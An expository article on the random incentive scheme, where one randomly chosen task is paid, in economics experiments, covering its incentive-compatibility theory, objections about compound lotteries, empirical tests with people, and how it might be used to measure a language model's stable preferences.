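# Measuring an AI model's stable preferences in sessions where one randomly chosen task is scored

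## What the design is and why only one task is scored

The random incentive scheme (RIS) is a payment rule for economics experiments. A participant answers many tasks in one session, the experimenter draws one at random, and only the answer to that task has any consequence. Suppose someone makes twenty choices, each between a sure sum of money and a gamble. The experimenter then rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 7, the participant receives whatever she picked in the seventh choice, either the sure sum or a play of the gamble, and the other nineteen choices have no effect. Because she doesn't know in advance which choice will count, experimenters hope she will answer each one as if it were the only one. Economists call this isolation, and when it holds, the experimenter learns twenty preferences but pays for only one choice.

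The same procedure could measure an AI language model's preferences or behavior, with a score in place of the money. Nearly all the evidence on the procedure comes from human participants.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a session of this kind with students at the University of California, Irvine. Each student completed two sets of twenty questions and then a short set of bets. In each of the forty questions, the student split 100 tokens between two accounts, whose value depended on the final price of a simulated stock or on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. In the worked example, a student puts 75 tokens worth 30 cents each in one account and 25 tokens worth 25 cents each in the other, and earns $22.50 or $6.25 depending on the stock's final price. Beforehand, an assistant had rolled two dice for each student, written down a task number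 and a question number, and sealed the note in an envelope, which the student received on entering the room. The instructions told students to decide each question "as if it is the question that determines your payment". Because the note was already sealed, students could more easily believe that their answers wouldn't affect which question was chosen, which makes that advice more credible.

### Many answers from one respondent

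A researcher could avoid the lottery by giving each person a single task and carrying out the choice. Nobody then has a reason to pick anything but the option they like best, as Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014) point out in a talk titled *Incentives in Experiments*. Economists judge the RIS against this single-task baseline. But the baseline yields only one answer per person, which is not enough to show whether a person's preferences are consistent.

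Checking that takes several choices. Someone who buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B has shown a preference for A. If she later buys B when A would have cost less, the two purchases contradict each other. Economists often summarise such contradictions in the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 when there are no contradictions, and it falls the more economists must shrink the person's budgets in the calculation to remove them. Echenique and colleagues also computed the index for 10,000 simulated participants who chose at random. These averaged 0.91 or 0.92 on either set of ten budgets and 0.87 on all twenty together. A random chooser therefore looks close to rational on ten questions, and it takes more questions to tell random choosers from rational ones.

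Experimenters also want to compare the same person under different conditions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 participants ten tasks in random order, picked from a pool of thirty. Every participant did some tasks alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a chatbot instructed to be more flattering. That gave about 15,100 decisions, with each person serving partly as their own control. Getting as many decisions from one task per person would have required ten times as many people.

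### What goes wrong when every answer pays

Paying participants for all ten or twenty tasks can change their answers, as an example from Ohio State University shows. Suppose a participant chooses between an apple and a left shoe, then between a banana and a right shoe. A single shoe is useless, so almost everybody would choose the fruit if asked either question alone. But if participants receive everything they choose, a sharp one will choose both shoes to get a pair. Economists call such goods complements because they are worth more together than apart.

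The shoe example is contrived, but the same problem arises in ordinary experiments with money. A person who hates risk may still choose a stock over a treasury bill in every question, because a portfolio of many stocks can carry little risk even when each one is risky. Earnings from one task can also affect choices in later ones. In *ExpEcon Methods*, his course slides on experimental design, Healy (2026) imagines a participant who keeps $90 of the $100 she could have shared with a stranger, then faces five choices between safer and riskier lotteries over a few dollars. The $90 may make her bolder, which is a wealth effect. Healy's overview talk, *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, cites Kagel and Levin's 1991 work on bidders who bid less after a win as an example.

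Hedging is harder to spot. In another of Healy's examples, two players each earn $1 if their moves match and nothing otherwise, and one of them also earns $1 for correctly guessing the other's move. If she makes the move she expects from the other player and reports that guess truthfully, she gets $2 when she is right and $0 when she is wrong. If she makes the same move but reports the opposite guess, she gets $1 for certain. Paying for both answers therefore gives a cautious player a reason to lie about her beliefs.

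Under the RIS the participant can only ever receive one shoe, or one stock, or the payment for either the game or the guess, so the bundles that caused the trouble never form. She instead faces a lottery over her own answers, and whether she answers truthfully depends on how she treats that lottery. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that the scheme is incentive compatible, meaning that she does best by giving her true favourite in every task, provided her preferences satisfy a condition called statewise monotonicity. Some designs can give participants another reason to misreport. In *I Choose For You* (2026), an experiment on choosing for another person, participants could in principle shade their first answer to influence later choices, and the design relies on isolation to rule this out.

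### Origin, names and use

The statistician Leonard Savage described the idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, in a passage that Healy quotes. A hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, nobody can properly ask him to choose between the shower and the beer, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage's remedy was to ask the man to rank all three, then to draw two at random and give him the one he had ranked higher.

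Savage wrote that he got the device from W. Allen Wallis and had since seen the French economist Maurice Allais use it. Economists usually say, as Healy does in his overview, that Savage credited it to Allais and that experimenters have used it since a 1965 study by Yaari. The 2014 talk by Azrieli and colleagues also lists a 1952 work by Wold among the sources of the idea. Several people probably arrived at it at about the same time. It is also called random problem selection, pay one randomly and the random lottery incentive mechanism, among other names.

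Paying for one random task was long a minority practice. Healy reports a count of 59 experiments published in 2011 in the five leading economics journals and *Experimental Economics*. Of these, 27 had only one task. Among the other 32, researchers paid for every task in 18 (56%), for one random task in 8 (25%) and for several random tasks in 4 (13%). One of the remaining two paid nothing and the other paid by rank. Among these 32 experiments, the RIS was more common when people decided alone (4 of 10) than when they played games against each other (4 of 22). Ohio State University describes paying for one random choice as the accepted standard today and credits the 2018 article for this. Two of the article's authors work there, and the university supports its claim with the article's more than 300 citations rather than a new count of experiments.

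### A language model as the respondent

A language model writes text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text before it, called the context. In a session, the context can include earlier tasks and the model's answers to them. A program then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get "A" in one run and "B" in the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.

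One answer from a model is one draw, so its preference between two options is better written as a probability, say 0.7 if it chooses A in 70 of 100 runs. How much the temperature matters depends on the measure. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on the models' average CCEI, for choices about risk or about sharing money. Individual answers can still change while such an average stays the same.

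Researchers distinguish stated preferences, which a respondent reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the respondent's choices. For example, a respondent might say it would rather write a poem than debug a program, or it might choose the poem when offered both tasks. With people the difference is usually obvious, because choosing means paying or working. A model gives both kinds of evidence as text, and may write "I choose the poem" in either case. The difference is whether the experimenter carries out the choice, so a session in which answers have no consequences collects only stated preferences, even if its questions look like choices.

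There are three ways to give a model a series of tasks. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, supports all three, and its paper measures the resources each one uses. In fresh-context presentation, which the paper calls single-item, each task starts a new conversation. In sequential presentation, the tasks follow one another in one conversation. In battery presentation, one prompt contains all the tasks and the model answers them in a single response.

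| Presentation | What the context holds at each answer | Calls | Input tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context | The current task | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | The current task, earlier tasks and the answers to them | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | All tasks, and the answers written so far | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

The calls and tokens are for one simulated survey respondent answering sixteen questions. The times are for 7,530 such respondents, three runs each, on Llama-3.3-70B. Sequential presentation is the slowest because the transcript grows with every question and the model has to process it again. The three arrangements also allow different kinds of carry-over, meaning any effect of the other tasks, or of their answers or outcomes, on the answer to a given task. Fresh contexts allow none. In a sequential session, only earlier tasks can affect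 an answer. In a battery, even the first answer can depend on the last question.

An RIS session on a model is either sequential or a battery. The single-task baseline instead gives the model each task in a fresh context, where that task is certain to count. This is an advantage of studying models, since a person can't be restarted between questions. One reason to use a session anyway is to save tokens, as the battery used about a sixth of the input tokens that fresh contexts did. The better reason is that people use models in long conversations and long runs of work, and a preference that appears only in an empty context may be a poor guide to what a model does there.

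### What "stable" means, and three open questions

A stable preference is a ranking, or a choice probability, that stays the same when the experimenter repeats the question, reorders the options, rewords the text or changes irrelevant parts of the context. A model that picks A in 70% of runs under every wording and order has a stable preference, though a weak one. If a model always picks whichever option comes last, it has no stable preference, but its choices split evenly across the two orders, so it looks indifferent. Kreutner and colleagues report a strong order effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which chose the same survey answer more than 20 times as often when it was last in the list as when it was first.

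Whether the RIS can measure a model's preferences depends on three questions, and no published experiment appears to have tested all three on a language model in one design. The first is whether the score matters to the model. A person takes each task seriously because she wants the money and the die could pick any task, but it is not clear what would give a model a similar reason. *Artificial Effort* (2026) addresses this by offering models pay for each correct answer, with no actual reward, and comparing the results with those from a neutral prompt. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's CCEI for choices about risk by only 0.004. The model may choose with the same care whatever is at stake, or the imaginary payment may never have mattered to it, and this result is consistent with both.

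Earlier tasks may also change later answers. In a sequential session, the input for each task includes the model's previous answers word for word. Scoring only one randomly chosen task keeps the payoffs from combining, as it does for people, but it doesn't remove anything from the context.

Finally, a respondent may not have a stable preference to measure. Even a perfect payment rule recovers only the preference a respondent has in the setting where the experimenter asks. Azrieli and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two even-odds gambles, one paying $10 or $5 and the other $15 or nothing. Some participants see only this choice, and others see it as the middle row of a list of five. If the two groups choose differently, the payment rule may have distorted the answers, or the rule may have worked perfectly and the list changed what people wanted. In the second case, both groups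 answered truthfully and the preference itself is, as Azrieli and colleagues put it, "not very 'stable'".

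## When scoring one random task reveals true preferences

We can tell a faulty payment rule from an unstable preference only if we know when the rule gives a respondent no reason to misreport. Azrieli and colleagues use a simple model to work out when that is. A session consists of tasks D1, D2, …, Dn. Each task is a set of options, such as {apple, banana}, and the respondent picks one option from each. Her picks form a list of answers m = (m1, m2, …, mn), where m1 is her pick in D1 and so on. She also has a ranking of all the options in the session, and her answer to a task is truthful if it is the option she ranks highest in that task.

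A payment rule specifies what she receives for every list of answers she could give. Under the RIS with a fair draw, she receives a lottery that gives her each of her answers with probability 1/n. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, write this lottery as (m1, 1/n; …; mn, 1/n). The options can be sums of money, pieces of fruit or gambles, and the difference will matter a lot later.

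Her ranking covers only single options, but the session gives her a lottery over them. Even if we know that someone likes apples more than bananas, we can't strictly infer how she feels about a coin flip between the two. Healy shows that without some assumption about how her ranking of options carries over to lotteries, no payment rule guarantees truthful answers in a session with more than one task. Any experimenter who wants honest answers to two questions is therefore assuming something about how people evaluate lotteries.

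### The proof

The RIS relies on the assumption of statewise monotonicity. If one gamble's prize is at least as good as another's for every outcome of the die, she likes that gamble at least as much. If its prize is also strictly better for some outcome that could happen, she likes it strictly more.

Take a session with three tasks: apple or banana, tea or coffee, pen or pencil. The respondent prefers the apple, the coffee and the pen. The table shows what she gets if she answers truthfully, and what she gets if she says "tea" in the second task.

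| Answers | Draw picks task 1 | Draw picks task 2 | Draw picks task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Apple | Coffee | Pen |
| One untruthful answer | Apple | Tea | Pen |

The two rows differ only when the draw picks task 2, and in that case the truthful row gives her something she likes more. By monotonicity, she prefers the truthful row.

The same argument works for any number of tasks. Let t1, …, tn be her true favourites and let m1, …, mn be any other list of answers. If the draw picks task i, the truthful list gives her ti and the other list gives her mi. Both options come from the set Di, and ti is her favourite in that set, so she does at least as well with ti. If at least one of the mi is not a favourite, she does strictly better with the truthful list when the draw picks that task, so monotonicity implies that she strictly prefers the truthful list.

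The proof holds as long as every task has some chance of counting. That chance doesn't have to be 1/n, so in theory a loaded die that picked task 1 in 99% of sessions would work just as well. The proof also involves no assumptions about how much she dislikes risk or whether she treats probabilities sensibly.

Savage had already noticed two conditions in his example of the hot man. The man must think that every pair of options could be drawn, and his preference between two options must be the same whether or not a third is available. The proof shows that he needs to meet much weaker requirements than later economists thought. According to Healy, they pointed out that the device also gives the man a lottery, and concluded that he must evaluate lotteries by expected utility, meaning that he multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and adds up the results.

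Healy requires that truthful answers leave participants strictly better off than any untruthful ones. If an experimenter pays everyone $10 regardless of their answers, participants do equally well whether they lie or tell the truth, so truth-telling is only weakly optimal and the answers could be anything. Auction designers can often accept such ties because they care about who gets the goods, but an experimenter cares about the answers themselves.

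### Other rules that would work

Azrieli and colleagues prove that, assuming only monotonicity, the RIS is "essentially the only incentive compatible mechanism".

The reason is that the theorem allows respondents to hold any beliefs about the die. Suppose a rule pays a respondent her second choice from some task whenever the die lands on 3. If she suspects that the die is loaded towards 3, she will do better by listing her real favourite second. A rule that works for every belief must therefore give her, on each face, the best thing she could have obtained on that face with any answer. Otherwise, someone who thinks that face is likely enough has a reason to lie.

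Two departures from the RIS remain, which is why the result includes the word "essentially". The experimenter can add die faces that pay a fixed prize, say $10 on a roll of 7, because the respondent's answers don't affect that prize. The experimenter can also pay for a choice that the respondent never made but that her answers determine. Suppose she chooses x over y, y over z, and x over z. The experimenter then knows that she would choose x from all three, so one face of the die could pay her favourite from {x, y, z}. This only works when the tasks overlap enough to determine the extra choice, and in most experiments they don't. Healy knows of one experiment that used this method, by Krajbich in 2011.

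Overlapping tasks also make cycles possible. A respondent might choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, which no ranking can produce. The plain RIS needs no special provision for this. It pays for whichever answer is drawn, and a respondent with a genuine ranking still does worse by answering in a cycle than by answering truthfully. A rule that pays for inferred choices must separately specify what to pay when the answers form a cycle, and must give nobody a reason to produce one on purpose.

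Paying for every task can also be incentive compatible, but it requires a different assumption, which Azrieli and colleagues call "no complementarities at the top". The respondent now receives everything she chose, and the assumption is that she prefers the bundle of her favourites from each task to any other bundle she could choose. The choices between fruit and single shoes violate this assumption because she prefers a pair of shoes to two pieces of fruit. Two options that she would never choose on their own can still complement each other, as long as she doesn't prefer the pair to her favourites.

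When the condition holds, paying for every task gives truthful answers, and without further assumptions it is again essentially the only rule that does. An experimenter who pays for several random tasks, say three out of twenty, needs a version of the same condition for bundles of three. Choosing between paying for one task and paying for all therefore means choosing between assumptions. For money and risk, the assumption behind paying for all is hard to defend, because wealth effects, hedging and diversified portfolios all violate it.

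### When everyone knows the odds

The uniqueness argument relied on the possibility that respondents distrust the die. *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries*, a 2020 paper by the same three economists, examines what changes when everyone accepts the stated probabilities, as people might with an ordinary coin or die.

Monotonicity then means that a respondent prefers any lottery that dominates another. One lottery dominates another if, for every option x, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving something at least as good as x, and a strictly higher chance for some x. The RIS still works because each lie moves some probability from an option the respondent likes more to one she likes less.

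Some other rules now work too. Suppose there are three tasks, {x, y}, {x, z} and {y, z}, and the respondent ranks x above y above z. Under the RIS she chooses x twice and y once, so she gets x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3. Healy considers a rule that instead infers her full ranking from her answers and gives her the top option with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Answering truthfully is always best for her under this rule. If she reports y as her favourite and x as second, she gets y with probability 0.6 and x with only 0.4. If she puts z second, she swaps a 0.4 chance of y for a 0.4 chance of z.

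That rule would fail with a respondent who distrusts the randomisation. For example, a ten-sided die might give her the option she ranked first on a roll of 1 to 6 and the option she ranked second on 7 to 10. She should rank her real favourite first if she believes the die is fair, but second if she thinks it lands on 7 to 10 more than half the time. If the probabilities were instead 0.4 for the first option and 0.6 for the second, the rule would fail even with respondents who trust the die, because they would all want to rank their favourite second.

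These extra rules also work only when tasks share options. The 2020 paper concludes that in an ordinary session, where each task has its own options, paying for one random decision is still the only broadly applicable rule that works for everyone who respects dominance.

### The objection from compound lotteries

Economists doubted the RIS long before anyone stated these theorems. Charles Holt raised the problem in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra gave it a more general form in 1987. Their objection applies when the options are themselves gambles. The session is then a compound lottery, or a lottery over lotteries, because the experimenter first draws a task and the respondent then plays the gamble she chose in it.

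Suppose a session has four tasks, each equally likely to be scored. One offers a choice between $5 for sure and an 80% chance of $7, with nothing otherwise. For simplicity, the other three pay nothing. Before the draw, the safe option gives the respondent a 25% chance of $5, and the risky option gives her a 20% chance of $7 (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). A respondent who reduces compound lotteries does this multiplication and cares only about the overall chance of each prize, so she treats the task as a choice between these two chances instead of between $5 for sure and an 80% chance of $7.

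Whether this changes her answer depends on whether she satisfies the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a mixture of A and a third lottery C to a mixture of B and C with the same probabilities. Here A is the sure $5, B is the 80% chance of $7, and C is getting nothing, which has a 75% chance in both mixtures. Someone who satisfies the axiom therefore makes the same choice in both versions. This includes anyone who maximizes expected utility, because mixing multiplies the difference in expected utility between A and B by 0.25 without changing its sign.

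Many people violate the axiom in choices like these, and economists have built theories to describe how. In rank-dependent utility, people replace probabilities with decision weights. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a well-known weighting function in 1992, which for prospective gains is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The function exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. It turns 0.8 into about 0.607, 0.25 into about 0.291 and 0.2 into about 0.261, and it leaves 1 unchanged. Suppose also that the respondent's utility is linear, so $7 is worth 7 to her.

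When this is the only question, she values the sure option at 5 and the risky one at 7 × 0.607, or about 4.25, so she takes the $5. In the session, if she multiplies out the probabilities, the sure option is worth 5 × 0.291, or about 1.45, and the risky one 7 × 0.261, or about 1.83, so she takes the risky option. Her choice under the RIS therefore shows a preference for risk that she doesn't have when the choice counts for certain.

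Her choice reverses because the ratio between the two decision weights changes. She chooses the risky option whenever the weight on $7 is more than 5/7, or about 71%, of the weight on $5. When the $5 is certain, going from a 100% chance to an 80% chance reduces the weight by almost 40%, so she takes the $5. Going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only about 10%, because she barely distinguishes between two modest chances, so she takes the risky option. A longer session makes each task less likely to count, which moves the $5 further from the certainty that made it attractive.

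In Holt's example, which Healy sets out, both tasks have real stakes. The first offers a choice between $1 for sure and a lottery L, which pays $3 or nothing with equal probability. The second offers L or $2 for sure. Each task has a 50% chance of being the one that counts. Suppose the respondent prefers $2 to L and L to $1. If she answers truthfully, she picks L in the first task and $2 in the second, which gives her a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. If she lies in the first task and takes the $1, she gets $1 or $2 with equal probability and no longer risks getting nothing. Healy notes that some rank-dependent preferences make lying more attractive than answering truthfully.

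We can check this with the same weighting function. With three possible prizes, the best prize gets the weight of its own probability. Each lower prize gets the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing better. With linear utility, the truth is worth about 1.427 and the lie about 1.421, so the respondent does slightly better by telling the truth. If her utility function also makes her slightly risk-averse, so that she values x dollars at x^0.9, then L alone is worth about 1.13, which is still more than the $1 (worth 1) and less than the $2 (worth about 1.87). But in the session, the truth is now worth about 1.30 and the lie about 1.36, so she does better by lying. A person who violates the independence axiom may therefore still answer truthfully, and whether she does can depend on small details of her preferences and of the other tasks.

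Karni and Safra studied a puzzle called preference reversal. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found that people often choose gamble A over gamble B and then put a lower price on A. Economists suspected that people were answering carelessly, so David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with proper incentives. They elicited prices with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, or BDM. The respondent states what a gamble is worth to her, and the experimenter draws a random amount of money. She gets the gamble if the amount is below her stated value, and the money otherwise.

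The BDM is closely related to the RIS. A respondent who states a value of $4 in effect answers a long list of questions of the form "the gamble or this much money?", choosing the gamble for every amount below $4 and the money from $4 up. The random draw then picks the question that counts. Karni and Safra wrote this out as a two-stage lottery, applied rank-dependent utility, and found a case in which a person who prefers A to B does best by stating a lower value for A than for B, so the payment rule makes her consistent preferences look inconsistent. They also proved that such reversals are impossible in every experiment of this kind if and only if preferences satisfy expected utility.

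Many economists took this to mean that the RIS works only for people who maximise expected utility. If so, experimenters could not use it for much of what they wanted to study. For example, they could not use it to test whether people violate the independence axiom, because they would have to assume beforehand that people satisfy it.

### Isolation without reduction

Healy points out that Karni and Safra's theorem tacitly assumes that people reduce compound lotteries to simple ones by multiplying out the probabilities. Someone who violates the independence axiom but doesn't do this can still answer every task truthfully.

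Calford and Chakraborty gave participants the $5 and $7 choice in three forms, each as a separate task. The table lists each form with the values implied by the weighting function and linear utility. For the two-stage form, the values are calculated as if the respondent first works out how much money each gamble is worth to her, then weights the 25% chance of getting that amount.

| Form | Safe option | Risky option | Value of safe | Value of risky |
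|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $5 for sure | 80% chance of $7 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Two-stage | 25% chance of getting $5 for sure | 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble for $7 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| Multiplied out | 25% chance of $5 | 20% chance of $7 | 1.45 | 1.83 |

This respondent treats the 80% gamble as equivalent to $4.25 in cash. In the two-stage form, she compares a 25% chance of $5 with a 25% chance of $4.25, and again chooses the $5. She would choose the risky option if the probabilities were multiplied out, so she violates the independence axiom. But an RIS session gives her the two-stage form, so she answers as she would if this were the only task.

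The independence axiom therefore combines two requirements. A person's choice must stay the same between the first row and the second, which the economist Uzi Segal called compound independence, and between the second row and the third, which is reduction. *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* notes that compound independence is essentially the same as monotonicity. The RIS needs only compound independence. Anyone whose choice changes between the first and third rows must break at least one of the two requirements, but that is a problem for the RIS only if she breaks compound independence. Healy's *Explaining the BDM* draws the same conclusion for the BDM and similar procedures, which require expected utility only if the respondent also reduces compound lotteries or does something similar.

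The RIS is incentive compatible under several theories of choice that don't assume expected utility. Healy lists Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory, in which people simplify a problem before evaluating it and ignore what its options have in common, as well as regret theory and theories in which people replace each second-stage gamble with its cash value, as in the table. Calford and Chakraborty make the same point about Loomes and Sugden's theory of disappointment, which drops independence but doesn't assume reduction.

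Monotonicity is more demanding for some options than for others. For fruit or sums of money, it only requires people to avoid getting something worse for no compensation, and few would object to that. It requires more for gambles, because a respondent who multiplies each gamble's probabilities by the die's sees a single lottery over dollar amounts, and she may prefer the lottery that includes the gamble she likes less on its own. An experimenter can therefore rely on monotonicity much more safely when measuring whether a respondent prefers writing a poem to fixing a program than when measuring her attitude to risk.

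Gambles with unknown odds cause a similar problem. Suppose a bag contains red and black chips in unknown proportions. One task offers a choice between a bet that pays $10 if a chip drawn from the bag is red and a fair coin toss for $9. A second task offers the same choice, but with black as the winning color. Many people dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, and would choose the coin in either task alone. But if the respondent chooses the bag both times in an RIS session, the experimenter's random draw decides whether she is betting on red or on black. Her chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the mix of chips, and she would win $10 instead of $9. The random draw removes the uncertainty she dislikes, so a researcher looking at her answers would wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind it.

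This happens only if she treats the session as one large problem. A 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy gives some idea of how common the right combination of traits is. Participants valued a $2 bet on each of four urns. One urn had five red and five black marbles, and another had an unknown mix. A lottery determined the contents of the other two, with every mix equally likely in one and only all-red or all-black possible in the other. A person who reduces compound lotteries gives both lottery urns the same value as the five-and-five urn, because all three offer a 50% chance of winning. A person who is neutral towards ambiguity gives the unknown urn the same value as the five-and-five urn.

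According to Healy's summary, 77% of Halevy's participants neither reduced compound lotteries nor were neutral to ambiguity, and 16% did both. Another 6% were neutral without reducing, and only 1% reduced compound lotteries while being averse (or attracted) to ambiguity. The RIS is most likely to distort the answers of that last group. Its small size is encouraging, though Halevy paid participants for all four valuations, and Healy asks whether that gave them a reason to be truthful. *Randomize at your own Risk*, however, found that about half of its ambiguity-averse participants appeared to integrate their choices into a single problem. The theory can't predict which kind of respondent an experimenter will get, so experimenters have to use people's actual answers to determine whether the RIS distorts them.

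### Cases the theorem leaves out

Some people violate monotonicity for reasons unrelated to reduction. For example, two tasks might each ask whether Ann or Bob should receive a prize. A respondent who slightly prefers Ann would guarantee her the prize by answering truthfully both times, but may think it fairer to name each person once so that both have an even chance. Healy lists such fairness concerns among the known exceptions. He also lists "irrational diversification", in which people vary their answers for no good reason. Someone guessing the colours of ten draws from a mostly red bag might say "blue" a few times even though "red" is the better guess every time.

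The theorem also assumes that the tasks are fixed in advance. If an early answer changes the later tasks, a respondent may have a reason to answer it dishonestly. Suppose the first task offers a, b and c, and the second offers the two she didn't choose. She likes a best and c least. If she is honest, she picks a and then b, but she could also pick b first and then a. When both tasks are equally likely to count, either order gives her an even chance of a or b, so she gains nothing by being honest. If the second task is more likely to count, she does better by lying. Healy's remedy is to work out what her answers imply for a fixed list of choices and reward her according to that list.

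Learning can have a similar effect even when the tasks are fixed. Suppose someone divides $10 with the same partner twice. Each time, she proposes either an equal split or $9 for herself and $1 for the partner, who can reject only the unequal offer. She may prefer the equal split but propose the unequal one first to find out whether the partner would accept it. To remove that motive, the experimenter can ask the partner beforehand whether he would accept, and then tell her his answer whichever split she proposes. A respondent who simply changes her mind during a session still does best by giving her current favourite in each remaining task, as long as she regards her earlier answers as settled.

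The theoretical model leaves out effort. Thinking carefully about a task might improve the respondent's prize by $1 if that task counts. In a session of twenty tasks, the expected gain is 5 cents, and she may decide that it isn't worth the effort. The proof shows that even a small chance of a task counting makes truthful reporting the best choice, assuming that she already knows her true preferences and can report them without effort.

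The model also doesn't allow for noise. A respondent in the theorem has one ranking and never makes a mistake, but real people often answer the same question differently the second time. *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* acknowledges that even the definition of incentive compatibility becomes unclear once behaviour is random, and Calford and Chakraborty extend the model to cover noisy answers. Noise matters more for language models, whose answers are usually random draws by design.

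The theorem also takes the respondent's ranking as given. If seeing the other tasks changes that ranking, Savage's second condition fails, and no payment rule can fix that.

Finally, the respondent has to care which prize she gets. If she is indifferent between all the options, each counts as a favourite, so any list of answers is truthful. The theorem still holds, but the experimenter learns nothing from it. A language model that doesn't care about any consequence of its score would be in this position. It might still give orderly answers, but the RIS would not be the reason.

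## Whether people answer differently when only one task is paid

To test whether the RIS distorts answers, economists randomly assign people to groups. One group does a full session under the RIS. Each of the other groups does just one task from that session, knowing that it will count. Suppose 45% of the RIS group choose the safe option in some task, but only 16% of the group given that task alone do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the 29-point gap comes either from something about the session or from chance. If no gap is larger than chance would produce, the answers are consistent with isolation. The test is expensive because a session of five tasks needs five extra groups of paid participants.

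### Early tests that found no difference

Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Does the Random-Lottery Incentive System Elicit True Preferences?*, ran the best-known early test. Their comparison group knew beforehand which task would count. Calford and Chakraborty list the result as consistent with people answering truthfully when one randomly chosen task is paid. Wakker (2007), in *Message to referees who want to embark on yet another discussion*, went further and wrote that the experiment had shown that the problem Holt raised does not occur in practice. He complained that more than half of the referees at economics journals still wanted to argue about it from scratch.

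In *The Impact of Incentives upon Risky Choice Experiments*, Beattie and Loomes (1997) tested whether incentives change people's choices between gambles. Most of the evidence against expected utility theory came from hypothetical choices or from long sessions in which only one decision would count, so the theory's defenders could question whether people had enough at stake for their choices to be good evidence. About 50 people in each group answered each question, and the results suggested that incentives make very little difference to simple choices between two gambles.

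In *On the Validity of the Random Lottery Incentive System*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) reported three experiments testing whether people's answers to one task are affected by the other tasks in the session. People in the comparison groups faced just one task each. With 38 to 62 people per question, they found no significant differences between the groups and concluded that sampling variation could adequately explain the gaps they saw.

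Groups of 40 or 50 people can't rule out much, though. Suppose about half of people choose each option, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With n people in each group, the gap has to be at least

2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

The smallest gap between two groups' answers that an experiment can reliably detect is 28 percentage points with 50 people per group and 20 points with 100. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take nearly 1,600 people per group for every question. The experiments of the 1990s therefore make very large distortions unlikely in the tasks they used, but they would usually have missed a distortion of 10 points, so Wakker's conclusion was too strong for such data.

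### Five choices between gambles

In *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk* (2015), Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt found differences in people's choices large enough to detect even in small groups. Their experiment used five choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. At Georgia State University, 231 people each made one of these choices for real money, and 235 made all five under one of six payment rules.

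Two groups of 40 people made choices under the RIS. One group saw all five pairs of options on slips of paper before choosing, while the other saw each pair only when it came up. At the end, a ball drawn from a bingo cage determined which pair counted, and a ball from another cage determined the gamble's outcome. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the safer option.

| Safer option | Riskier option | One task | RIS, pairs shown in advance | RIS, pairs not shown in advance |
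|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $5 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| $6 for sure | 80% chance of $10 | 15.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 25% chance of $6 | 20% chance of $10 | 27.6 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| 25% chance of $6, 75% chance of $12 | 5% chance of nothing, 20% chance of $10, 75% chance of $12 | 28.9 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| $18 for sure | 20% chance of $12, 80% chance of $22 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

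The gaps are widest in the choice between $6 and an 80% chance of $10. There, the one-task group and the RIS group that didn't see the pairs in advance differ by 29 points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 47), so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the choice between small chances of $3 and $5, the same two groups differ by only 2 points, but the interval runs from 24 points lower under the RIS to 20 points higher, so a sizeable distortion is still possible.

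Pooling all five choices, Cox and colleagues estimate that an average participant picks the riskier gamble 72% of the time in a single task. Under the RIS, the figure is 62% when participants see the pairs in advance and 56% when they don't. Both differences are statistically significant, though the smaller one only narrowly (p = 0.043).

As in the $5 and $7 example, someone who multiplies out the probabilities and puts extra weight on certainty should take more risks in a session than when given one task alone. But these participants took the sure $6 about three times as often in a session. The calculation that worried Holt, Karni and Safra therefore doesn't easily explain the result, even though participants don't seem to have treated each task in isolation.

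Earlier tasks can't explain all of the difference either. Participants who hadn't seen the pairs in advance were already more cautious than the one-task groups in their first choice, when they knew only that more choices would follow and that this one might not count. This comparison uses only 40 first choices, so it needs repeating.

The payment rule also affected the conclusions an economist might draw about people in general. The last choice in the table is the $6 choice with $12 added to every prize. In the one-task groups, the share choosing the safer option rose from 15.5% to 38.5% when the experimenters added the $12, which suggests that people become more cautious as the amounts grow. The change was not statistically significant under either version of the RIS, so an economist who used only the RIS would have concluded that the extra $12 made no difference.

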